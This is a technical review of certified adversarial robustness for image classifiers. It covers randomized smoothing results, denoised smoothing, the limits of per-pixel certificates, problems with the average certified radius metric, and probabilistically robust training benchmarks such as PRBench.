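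| Noise scale σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The best results were thus 49 percent at radius 0.5, 37 percent at radius 1 and 12 percent at radius 3. The zeros come from the sampling cap and do not mean that g had adversarial examples at those distances. (A summary table in the paper lists σ = 0.5 for the 19 percent at radius 2, but the cap rules this out, and the detailed results give σ = 1.)

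These were the first certified results of this size on ImageNet, where other certification methods could not handle large enough networks. But the radii were small. A perturbation of length 1 can change one input value over its full range or a thousand values by about 8/255 each, while the noise at σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 97.

The chance of a wrong certificate makes little difference to these figures. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction for it, which changes 49 percent to at least 48 percent, with 99.9 percent confidence. The choice of pictures matters more, since accuracy measured on 500 pictures has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

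### How close is the certificate to the true radius?

If f is a two-class linear classifier, its smoothed version g has an adversarial example just beyond the certified radius. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen and colleagues tested whether this is also true of a real network by attacking an ImageNet classifier smoothed with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.25. For pictures that it classified correctly with a certified radius R, they searched for adversarial examples at distances greater than R. The attack succeeded on 17 percent of these pictures within 1.5R and on 53 percent within 2R.

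For about half the pictures, the true radius of g was therefore less than twice the certified one. The other pictures may have a much larger true radius, or the attack may have failed on them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack did not optimise quite the right quantity. It tried to maximise the average loss of the noisy copies, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, but g's prediction depends on how many copies the network puts in the wrong class.

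These goals can conflict. Suppose there are two classes, and one perturbation leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.9 on 90 percent of the noisy copies but reduces it to one in ten billion on the rest. The average loss is 2.4, although the correct class still wins g's vote easily. Another perturbation reduces the probability to 0.4 on every copy, so every copy is misclassified, but the average loss is 0.9. Maximizing the average loss would therefore select the first perturbation, even though only the second changes g's prediction.

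Salman and colleagues corrected this by averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm. They tested their attack on the smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues. With one noisy copy per step, it was weaker than an ordinary attack on the base classifier. With more copies, up to 128, it became stronger and narrowed the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy. Part of that gap therefore came from weak attacks. The rest could come from stronger attacks that nobody has found, from the lower confidence bound, or from decision regions that are not half-spaces, and attacks alone cannot separate these causes.

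### Can each input have its own noise scale?

A single noise scale suits some inputs badly. An input far from any boundary would get a larger radius with more noise, while an input in a narrow region may change class unless the noise is weak. An apparent remedy is to choose the best σ for each input, or to use each input's persistence, and report σΦ⁻¹(p) as the radius.

Each of these radii is valid for a different smoothed classifier, one that uses the corresponding σ for every input, so no single classifier has all of them. If a classifier instead chooses σ separately for each input, the attacked input may get a different σ from the original, and the theorem no longer applies.

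The earlier cat-and-dog example shows how badly this can fail. The classifier labels the noisy copies "cat" at σ = 0.2 but "dog" at σ = 0.1, and the certified radius at σ = 0.2 reaches the sampling cap of 0.76. If the selection rule assigns σ = 0.1 to a very close input, the prediction changes to "dog" well inside the supposedly certified radius.

In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) choose σ at each input to maximise the certified radius. They acknowledge that existing certificates do not directly cover the resulting classifier, so they add a memory to make it certifiable. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021) report that an earlier version of the 2020 paper lacked this correction, and they regard that version's results and those of two similar papers as invalid. *Towards Strong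 Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises the same concern about later methods whose noise depends on the input and the perturbation.

Súkeník and colleagues worked out what a valid certificate would require when the noise scales at the original and attacked inputs differ. The worst-case classifier then returns the wrong class inside a ball if the attacked input has weaker noise, or outside a ball if it has stronger noise. With equal noise, the region is a half-space.

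In high dimensions, this makes even small differences in σ dangerous. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture has a stability probability of 0.999 at σ = 0.5. Only 0.1 percent of its noise vectors are shorter than 26.6, so f could return another class everywhere within 26.6 of the picture and still be this stable. If σ were the same at every input, this stability would still certify a radius of 1.55. But at σ = 0.48, half of all noise vectors are shorter than 26.6, so the majority vote at a neighbouring input with only 4 percent less noise could go to another class, however close that input is to the picture.

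The general theorem rules out any certificate for this stability probability if a neighbour's noise scale is less than 0.953 times the original. For an ImageNet image with 196,608 values, the limit is 0.994. These limits apply even at a distance of zero, so in practice the scales have to be even closer.

Súkeník and colleagues make the certificate valid by requiring the logarithm of σ to change by at most r per unit of distance. An input attacked within distance R then has a noise scale between σe^(−rR) and σe^(rR). The certified radius is the largest R up to which the predicted class wins in the worst case at both of these extremes. This radius is never larger than the one constant noise would give with the same σ and stability probability, so any gain has to come from using a better σ at some inputs.

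Their experiments set r to 0.01 or 0.02, which lets σ change by only 1 or 2 percent per unit of distance. They added more noise to pictures far from their nearest neighbours in the training data. On CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, this method certified more pictures than constant noise at base scales of 0.12 and 0.25, mainly by softening the sampling cap, but it generally did worse at 0.5. Numerical problems prevented them from using it on ImageNet.

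Another approach restores a valid certificate by dividing the input space into regions, each with a constant σ, and keeping every certified ball within one region. Súkeník and colleagues describe the memory used by Alfarra and colleagues as very similar. In the version they analyse, however, the regions depend on the order in which inputs arrive. An attacker who controls that order could influence the classifier, and restarting the system would produce a different classifier, to which the old certificates would not apply.

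## How large are the guarantees in practice, and what limits them?

The best reported certified accuracy on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 is now 74 percent, up from 49 percent in 2019. The formula for the radius has hardly changed since then. Most of the gain comes from base classifiers that classify noisy images more accurately.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, removed the noise with an image generator before classifying. They also collected the best results from methods that only improved the training. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, then trained the classifier to tolerate the denoiser's mistakes. These are the certified accuracies on ImageNet:

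| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% |
| Best training method without a denoiser, to 2022 | 57% | 44.6% | 39.8% | 30.4% | 23.4% |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% |

And on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1 |
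|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training, 2019 | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% |
| Best training method without a denoiser, to 2022 | 74.9% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 39.8% |
| Carlini and colleagues, with fine-tuning | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6% | 62.8% | 54.6% | 46.6% |

Each figure uses the noise scale that works best at that radius, so a single classifier usually does not achieve every figure in a row. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 100 ImageNet images, which gives a standard error of 4 to 5 percentage points. Their 74 percent at radius 0.5 is therefore not clearly better than the 71.1 percent that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images, but the gap at radius 1.5 is too large to be due to chance.

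Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, combine noise with limits on how much each block of the network can amplify a change. They report 55.6 percent on ImageNet at radius 0.5. The radii may be mislabelled, since the paper's figures for ordinary smoothing match the 2019 results at twice the stated radius. The proof also has a problem. Each block can double a change, and they claim that a whole stack of blocks can at most double it too. In general these factors multiply, so ten blocks could amplify a change 1,024 times.

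### Removing the noise before classifying

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced the idea of placing a denoiser, a network that removes noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The smoothing theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier. The classifier doesn't need retraining, so the method can even certify an online image-recognition service whose internals are secret. But the denoisers of the time were too weak for the method to match noise training. At radius 0.5 on ImageNet, it certified 33 percent of pictures, compared with 49 percent for noise training.

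Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model instead, a type of image generator that learns to undo noise. During training, the model sees mixtures of the form √α·x + √(1 − α)·z, where x is a picture and z is standard Gaussian noise, and learns to recover x. The value of α falls from 1 towards 0 over a fixed schedule of steps, as the noise takes over. Their procedure is short:

1. Add noise of scale σ to the picture.
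2. Find the step at which (1 − α)/α = σ², and multiply the noisy copy by √α. The copy now has the mixture of picture and noise that the model expects at that step.
3. Run the model once to estimate the clean picture.
4. Classify the estimate with an ordinary classifier.
5. Repeat with fresh noise, 10,000 times for ImageNet or 100,000 times for CIFAR-10, and compute the certified radius from the votes.

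For example, the diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1 instead of the usual 0 to 1, which doubles all distances. Noise with σ = 0.5 on the usual scale therefore becomes noise with σ = 1, so α is 0.5 and the picture and the noise have equal weights.

Image generators normally take hundreds of small steps and add a little fresh noise after each one. This produces sharper pictures, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate after a single step. They suggest that the fresh noise destroys information about the original, so the generator has to guess the missing details. A single step also takes hundreds of times less computation. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also finds that extra steps add variance. Taking a vote over five denoised versions of each noisy copy reduced the variance and raised certified accuracy, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures.

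A good denoiser seems to help mainly by letting smoothing use a strong classifier that was never trained on noise. Carlini and colleagues used large classifiers trained on extra data, including one with 305 million parameters for ImageNet. Hedayatnia and colleagues tried the same approach on CIFAR-10 with a much smaller network, an ordinarily trained ResNet-110. It certified 45.2 percent of pictures at radius 0.5 and 23.0 percent at radius 1, almost the same as noise training achieved in 2019.

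The denoiser's mistakes become a problem at large noise scales. If the model estimates the noise as ẑ instead of z, the denoised picture differs from the original by σ(z − ẑ), so the same estimation error changes the picture more when σ is larger. Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned classifiers on randomly chosen denoised pictures. Hedayatnia and colleagues draw noise at random, change it by one gradient step to make the denoised picture harder to classify, and train on the result. On ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy from 49 to 56 percent at radius 1.5 and from 22 to 29 percent at radius 3.

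### Why more noise eventually stops helping

A larger certified radius requires more noise, which costs accuracy. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with the denoiser and classifier that Carlini and colleagues used, without fine-tuning:

| Noise scale σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
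| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 0% |
| 1 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 4.9% |

With 10,000 noisy copies per picture, the largest radius that could be certified was 3.2σ. Certifying any picture at radius 2 required so much noise that the classifier was wrong or undecided on more than half of the unattacked pictures.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a geometric reason for the loss. As σ grows, the certified radius rises and then falls to zero, because the class's region disappears from the smoothed classifier. The effect is strongest for bounded or narrow regions. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture lies at the centre of a ball of its own class with radius 10. If the certified radius is estimated from 100,000 noisy copies, it rises to about 0.65 near σ = 0.17, then drops to zero just above σ = 0.18 because most copies now fall outside the ball. For an ImageNet picture with 150,528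 values in a ball of the same size, the radius peaks at only about 0.1, since the same σ produces a much longer noise vector.

The best noise scale σ thus differs from picture to picture, but choosing it separately for each input invalidates the usual certificate. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* addresses this with two smoothed classifiers. The first chooses σ from a short list, and CERTIFY finds a radius within which that choice cannot change. The second predicts the class using the chosen σ and gets its own certified radius. Within the smaller of the two radii, σ is constant and the ordinary theorem applies. The two certificates' failure probabilities add up, so each is allowed half of the permitted total.

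This guarantee is valid, and certification takes only about 60 percent longer than usual. The method did better than an earlier input-dependent method at most radii, but it did not beat a well-chosen constant σ at small and medium radii. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it certified 45.3 percent of pictures, compared with 57.0 percent for a constant σ of 0.25. On ImageNet, a constant σ of 0.5 did slightly better at every reported radius up to 1.5. The method's advantage on CIFAR-10 is that one classifier gives useful certificates at both small and large radii.

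### Changes to every pixel

Many attacks limit the change to each pixel value instead of its total length across the image. A change of ε to each of n values has length ε√n, so a Euclidean certificate of radius R covers per-pixel changes of only R/√n. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 covers changes of about 2.3/255. On ImageNet, the same radius covers a third of 1/255, which is less than one brightness level. A common attack limit of 8/255 allows a change of length 12.2 on ImageNet, four times the largest radius in the table above.

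A different kind of noise might be expected to do better, since Gaussian noise suits Euclidean distance. A simple classifier shows why independent noise of any shape runs into the same limit:

1. Let the noise have mean zero and standard deviation s in each pixel, with any distribution of finite variance. The sum of the noise over all n pixels is then approximately normal with standard deviation s√n.
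2. Let the base classifier add up all the pixel values, and return "cat" if the total is below a threshold and "dog" otherwise. Place the threshold Φ⁻¹(p)·s√n above the picture's own total, so that a share p of the noisy copies are cats.
3. Now raise every pixel by ε. The total rises by nε.
4. The majority changes to "dog" once nε exceeds Φ⁻¹(p)·s√n, which means once ε exceeds sΦ⁻¹(p)/√n.
5. A certificate based only on p and the noise cannot tell this classifier from any other with the same p. It therefore cannot promise more than sΦ⁻¹(p)/√n to any of them.

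Gaussian noise already achieves this limit, which is the Euclidean radius σΦ⁻¹(p) divided by √n. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) concludes more generally that no distribution of independent noise improves much on how the Gaussian certificate depends on n.

Blum, Dick and colleagues, in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020), extended the limit to all kinds of noise, including noise correlated between pixels. To guarantee robustness to per-pixel changes of ε for all base classifiers, the noise must have a variance at least of order nε²(1 − δ)/δ² in 99 percent of the pixels, where δ is the gap in score between the top two classes. The standard deviation must therefore grow like √n, so an image with four times as many pixels needs twice as much noise in each. Yang, Duan and colleagues,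 in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020), proved a similar limit for certificates based on vote shares.

If the classifier gave the same label to all 100,000 noisy copies of an image, certifying changes of 8/255 on ImageNet would still take Gaussian noise with σ = 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. No classifier could recognise much in such pictures. These results don't rule out certificates that use information about the base classifier beyond its votes.

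### What the vote shares leave out

The usual certificate does not account for how the losing votes are divided among the other classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) notes that this reduces the guarantee most when σ is large, because the votes then spread over many classes. The formula that includes the runner-up's share avoids this loss, but it requires the estimates for the top class and the runner-up to be correct at the same time.

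Even the complete list of vote shares doesn't determine where the errors lie. For the CIFAR-10 picture in the ball of radius 10, with σ = 0.17, the certified radius is 0.65, but the smoothed classifier keeps its class up to a distance of about 3.3. The certificate has to allow for a flat boundary, which would produce the same vote shares. Votes at a second noise scale could rule that boundary out. At σ = 0.19 almost no noisy copies stay in the ball, whereas more than half would stay on the input's side of a flat boundary at any noise scale. A certificate that combined both measurements could therefore be larger in principle, but it would require more sampling.

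### Average certified radius

Researchers often summarise a smoothed classifier by its average certified radius, counting the radius as zero for each picture it gets wrong. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that seven of thirteen conference papers from 2020 to 2024 claimed the best results based on this average, although they did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

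They prove that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average. A classifier that always returns the same class gets a unanimous vote on every picture, so its certified radius on the pictures it gets right grows without limit as one draws more noisy copies. Consider a dataset with two equally common classes and σ = 1, and compare this classifier with one that is right on 90 percent of the noisy copies of every picture:

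| Noisy copies per picture | Always the same class | Right on 90% of copies of every picture |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as the number of copies increases. With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier averages 1.91 and the other cannot exceed 1.28, even though the constant classifier is wrong on half of the pictures and the other gets every picture right after the vote.

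This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises very steeply near 1. Raising a picture's share of correct votes from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.76σ to its radius. Raising the share from 0 to 0.76 adds slightly less, even though it turns a misclassified picture into a correctly classified one. Pictures with a share below one half add nothing to the average radius, so improving them has no effect unless their share rises above one half.

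To test whether easy pictures really drive the published gains, Sun and colleagues built a training method that concentrates on them. It trains on noisy pictures for a while and then discards every training picture that the network still gets wrong too often under noise. It shows the network the remaining pictures more often if their certified radius is large, and it searches for noise of the usual length that still causes errors. They compared it on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5 with plain noise training and with CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest average:

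| Training | Average radius | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Focus on easy pictures | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The method that discards hard pictures has the highest average and the lowest accuracy at radius 0. But the specialised methods also certify many more pictures at radius 1 and beyond, so they have made real progress at large radii, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. The average does not show that this progress came with lower accuracy on hard pictures. In a face-recognition system, for example, those could be pictures of particular people.

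They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all noise scales when everyone uses the same number of noisy copies and the same failure probability. When these settings differ, they recommend showing how the share of correct votes is distributed over the test pictures, estimated from a large sample such as 100,000 copies. If one model has more pictures than another above every share from one half upwards, it is better at that noise scale whatever the sampling budget. The distribution is more informative because a reader can calculate from it the certified accuracy at any radius. Taking the best result at each radius can combine several classifiers into a curve that none of them achieves.

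### Replacing the samples with a calculation

*LipNeXt* (2026), which develops networks with deterministic guarantees, objects to smoothing because a certificate can be false and certification takes thousands of runs of the network. Lowering the risk of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only about twice as many noisy copies for the same radius, but the need for thousands of runs is harder to avoid.

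Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to avoid most of it by calculating how noise affects the class scores:

1. Run the network once on the original picture, and compute how its internal features change with each input value.
2. Assume that the features change linearly with the noise. The class scores then follow an approximately normal distribution, which also includes some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer.
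3. Replace this distribution with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 such lists, which takes little time, and count how often the predicted class has the highest probability.
5. Compute a lower confidence bound from this count and put it into the usual formula for the radius.

The confidence bound covers the random draws in step 4 but not the approximations in steps 2 and 3. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet approximation is close when the scores vary little, but they do not add the remaining error to the bound. The linear approximation also requires short noise vectors, but at σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the noise typically has a length of 28.

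Their own results suggest that the approximation fails. For networks trained without noise and σ = 0.5, their method reports a certified accuracy of 75.2 percent at radius 1 on CIFAR-10. That radius requires the correct class to win at least 97.7 percent of a picture's noisy copies. When noisy copies were actually sampled, also for networks trained without noise, no picture met this requirement, and only 8.4 percent of pictures were certified even at radius 0. The shares calculated by their method must therefore be far too high for most pictures, and the resulting radii are not valid certificates for the smoothed classifier.

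Faster methods have cut certification times from 9.8 to 0.7 seconds per picture on CIFAR-10 and from 691 to 1.4 seconds for a small network on a Raspberry Pi. But a fast estimate works as a guarantee only if it never exceeds the true radius. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), which trains a second network to predict the outcome of the sampling, overestimated the radius for about a fifth of CIFAR-10 test pictures, by roughly 30 percent on average.

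### Discarding some of the noisy copies

Some systems discard certain noisy copies before counting votes, such as those that violate a physical constraint or those on which the classifier is unsure. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, show that the usual formula can then certify too large a radius. If a filter rejects nine out of ten copies and one class wins 90 percent of the rest, it wins only 9 percent of all copies. The theorem applies to this 9 percent, because the share of copies the filter keeps can change as the input moves.

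Their simplest example has a single input value and σ = 1. The filter keeps noisy copies below −1 or above 1, and the classifier labels the two sides differently. The majority label among the kept copies changes when the input crosses 0. For an input at −0.1, 57.6 percent of the kept copies are below −1, and the usual formula certifies a radius of 0.19, which is too large because the boundary is only 0.1 away. Of all copies, including those the filter discards, 18.4 percent are below −1 and 13.6 percent are above 1. The version of the formula that uses both of these shares gives a radius of exactly 0.1.

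This correction only requires including the rejected copies in the total, so it needs no extra runs of the classifier. It is valid for any filter that stays the same for all inputs. The usual formula is safe without the correction if the points the filter keeps form a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, such as the set of valid pixel values. The formula is also safe with a denoiser, which changes each copy but discards none.

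For other filters, the correction can be very cautious. Khilji and colleagues derived an alternative that relies on a proven limit on how widely the kept copies spread, wherever the input moves. In an example where the true distance is 0.1, the correction certifies 0.041 and the alternative 0.095, while the uncorrected formula gives an invalid 0.119. On an image classifier with a learned filter, the alternative also certified more images than the correction did. For another published filter, which rejects low-confidence copies, they found that the class sometimes changed within the radius given by the uncorrected formula.

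### Guarantees that hold only on average

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, save computation by giving an explicitly weaker guarantee. Their proxy certificate is a quick test, such as checking whether the classifier's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold with a few unlabelled pictures held out from the training data. The test gives a false approval when it accepts a picture whose prediction the attack has changed. The method keeps the average rate of false approvals below a chosen limit for any attack within the radius.

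The guarantee assumes that the original pictures encountered in use come from the same distribution as the calibration pictures. It holds only on average over pictures, noise and possible calibration sets. It can therefore fail for a particular picture or class, and an unlucky calibration set can push the rate above the limit.

The simplest version allows for attacks by using a lower limit on the false approval rate during calibration. With Gaussian noise, the limit drops from a to Φ(Φ⁻¹(a) − r/σ) for attacks of length r. For a = 5 percent, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, the new limit is 2.7 percent. At r = 1 it would be about 0.013 percent, and confirming such a low rate takes at least 7,500 calibration pictures, even with no false approvals. The method is therefore most practical when r is small.

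They tested it on ImageNet at radius 0.14 with these settings:

| Method | Pictures certified | Network runs per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy certificate alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Proxy certificate, then ordinary smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

The test needs only one run, but the vote that determines the class takes another 50, so the overall saving is about 39-fold. The paper's figure of 1,950-fold covers certification alone. The measured error rate was 2.29 percent. The 5 percent limit is a share of all pictures, and the proxy alone accepted only 56 percent of them, so up to 9 percent of its approvals could be false without breaking the guarantee.

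A guarantee that holds on average may be enough for a service that receives ordinary pictures, some of which an attacker has altered. It gives much less protection if the attacker also chooses the original pictures, because they can keep submitting the kind of picture on which the test fails.

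## Does training for stability under noise protect against attack?

A smoothing certificate does not protect a base classifier that runs without the vote over noisy copies, so it would be useful if the base classifier resisted attack by itself. Training it to be stable under noise barely helps when the noise is no stronger than the attacker's limit. Training against attacks, however, usually makes a network more stable under noise as well.

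### What each method minimises

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Let ℓ be the loss on a picture after adding a perturbation δ. Since ℓ depends on δ, each picture has many possible losses. The methods differ in how they combine these into one number per picture, which they then average over the training pictures.

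Suppose a picture has 100 equally likely perturbations. The loss is 0.1 for 97 of them, 2 for two of them and 8 for the last:

| Training aim | Number to minimise for each picture | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss under noise | E[ℓ] | 0.22 |
| Worst-case loss | max ℓ over all allowed perturbations | 8 |
| All but a share ρ | the smallest u such that ℓ exceeds u with probability at most ρ | 0.1 for ρ = 5% |
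| Tail average | the smallest value, over all α, of α + E[max(ℓ − α, 0)]/ρ | 2.44 for ρ = 5% |

Gaussian data augmentation minimises the average loss, while adversarial training aims to minimise the worst-case loss. Nobody can compute the exact worst-case loss for a large network, so adversarial training uses the highest loss an attack finds.

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) proposed the third aim as a compromise. If we count errors instead of losses, a picture fails when more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations cause an error. Passing is therefore the same as (γ, σ)-stability with γ = 1 − ρ, except that Robey and colleagues compare predictions with the true label and use uniform noise in their experiments.

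In *Robustness between the worst and average case*, Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021) had already argued for a sliding scale between random and worst-case perturbations. Their scale uses (E[ℓ^q])^(1/q), which is the average loss for q = 1 and approaches the worst-case loss as q grows. In the example, its value is 0.85 for q = 2 and 5.0 for q = 10. Robey and colleagues object that this quantity is hard to compute during training and that q has no clear meaning, whereas ρ is the share of perturbations one is willing to get wrong.

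### Making the middle course trainable

The third aim is hard to minimise directly. In the example, a small improvement on any of the three bad perturbations would not change its value. Robey and colleagues therefore minimise the tail average (known in finance as conditional value at risk), which is the average loss over the worst share ρ of perturbations. The tail average is never smaller than the third aim, so reducing it lowers an upper limit on the third aim.

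The formula in the table avoids having to sort the losses. The best α is the level that a share ρ of the losses exceed, and training finds it along the way:

1. Draw random perturbations of each picture and compute their losses.
2. Raise α if more than a share ρ of the losses exceed it, and lower it otherwise. Repeat this a few times with new draws.
3. Adjust the network's weights to reduce only the losses above α.

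The number of draws limits what this can achieve. With 20 draws per picture, an exact tail average for any ρ of 5 percent or less is the largest of the 20 losses. In thousands of dimensions, 20 random draws are very unlikely to include anything close to the worst perturbation.

### Why the middle course costs so little accuracy

Robey and colleagues analyse two classes, each a spherical Gaussian cloud, with perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε. A linear classifier that must handle every perturbation has to tolerate a shift of ε towards its boundary. If it may fail on a share ρ of perturbations, it only has to tolerate the shift that a share ρ of them exceed. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, that shift is 0.042ε for ρ = 1 percent and 0.086ε for ρ = one in a million. They prove that the resulting loss of accuracy shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows for any ρ above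 zero, though it does not for ρ = 0.

This result also shows why the middle course offers so little protection. A picture can meet the 99 percent requirement while only 0.042ε from a flat boundary, so an attacker who can move it by up to ε can easily push it across.

They also prove that for some families of classifiers, learning to handle most perturbations takes far fewer training examples than learning to handle all of them. The paper's introduction states this result more generally than the theorem does, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats that statement. Raman, Tewari and Subedi show in *Probabilistically Robust PAC Learning* that for some families simple enough for ordinary learning, a learner that must choose a classifier from the family cannot meet the weaker requirement of handling most perturbations.

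The experiments of Robey and colleagues fit the geometry. For CIFAR-10 they used uniform noise of up to 8/255 per colour value, and gave the attacker the same limit:

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Pictures classified correctly in at least 99% of noisy copies | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial | 84.4% | 82.3% | 47.1% |
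| Tail average | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |

The tail average gives the best stability with almost no loss of accuracy, but at the settings that achieve this, it does no better under attack than ordinary training. On handwritten digits, its accuracy under attack was 26 percent, compared with 94 percent for adversarial training. Robey and colleagues found that smaller values of ρ increased accuracy under attack but reduced it on unaltered pictures.

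### The PRBench comparison

PRBench, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, compares about a dozen training methods on 229 models. The models have ten designs, from a four-layer convolutional network to a vision transformer with 307 million parameters. The seven datasets include handwritten digits, photographed house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two reduced versions of ImageNet. The methods fall into these groups:

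- ordinary training
- training on uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise (Laplace noise produces extreme values more often than Gaussian noise), and training on the tail average
- six kinds of adversarial training, including the standard method, which uses projected gradient descent (PGD), and TRADES, which penalises differences between the predictions for a picture and its attacked version
- AT-PR, a hybrid that runs several attacks on each picture and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it

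The noise and the attacks in training stay within 8/255 per colour value, except for handwritten digits, where the limit is 0.3. To measure stability, Zhang and colleagues draw 100 random perturbations of each test picture, with limits from 0.03 to 0.12 per value. The attacks they use for testing include AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. These are the results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10:

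| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Stability, noise up to 0.03 | Stability, noise up to 0.12 | Seconds per pass through the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 3 |
| Tail average | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 30 |
| Adversarial (TRADES) | 83.3% | 49.0% | 99.6% | 94.6% | 25 |
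| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 160 |

Adversarial training gives the most stable networks even though it doesn't train for stability under noise, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that stability comes "for free". Part of this follows logically, since if no perturbation within a limit changes the prediction, no random one within that limit can. But the networks were also stable at four times the training limit, and on many pictures whose predictions an attack could change. A nearly flat decision boundary would explain both, because moving it away from a picture to stop attacks also means that less of the noise crosses it.

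Training on the tail average gave lower accuracy and stability here than plain noise training, and it took 20 times as long. It also took twice as long as adversarial training, although Robey and colleagues had presented it as requiring considerably less computation.

### Which pictures count?

The stability scores in PRBench cover only the pictures that a network classifies correctly without noise. An adversarially trained network gets 16 percent of unaltered pictures wrong, and none of these lower its score. Zhang and colleagues excluded misclassified pictures because staying wrong under noise is not a useful kind of robustness. They regard this as a correction to the code of Robey and colleagues, which includes every picture. But that code already counts a picture that stays wrong as a failure, because it compares each prediction with the true label.

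Multiplying each PRBench score by the network's accuracy gives roughly the share of all noisy pictures that it classifies correctly:

| Training | Uniform noise up to 0.03 | Uniform noise up to 0.1 | Uniform noise up to 0.12 | Gaussian noise, limit 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% | 58% | 45% | 29% |
| Gaussian noise | 93% | 86% | 80% | 66% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 84% | 81% | 80% | 77% |

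Measured as a share of all pictures, stability is better with noise training under weak noise and with adversarial training under the strongest noise. This measure also explains most of the disagreement with Robey and colleagues about adversarial training. In PRBench, 98.0 percent of the pictures classified correctly after adversarial training stay correct in at least 99 percent of noisy copies. That is 82.2 percent of all pictures, almost the same as the 82.3 percent Robey and colleagues report. The share of all pictures is needed to estimate how often a deployed network will be right, but the PRBench score is better for studying stability separately from accuracy.

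Adversarially trained networks also lose more of their robustness on new pictures. The PGD network's accuracy under attack was 25 percentage points lower on test pictures than on training pictures, and its stability score was 11 points lower. For the network trained with uniform noise, the stability score was 5 points lower on test pictures. Its accuracy under attack barely differed between the two sets, but only because it was close to zero on both.

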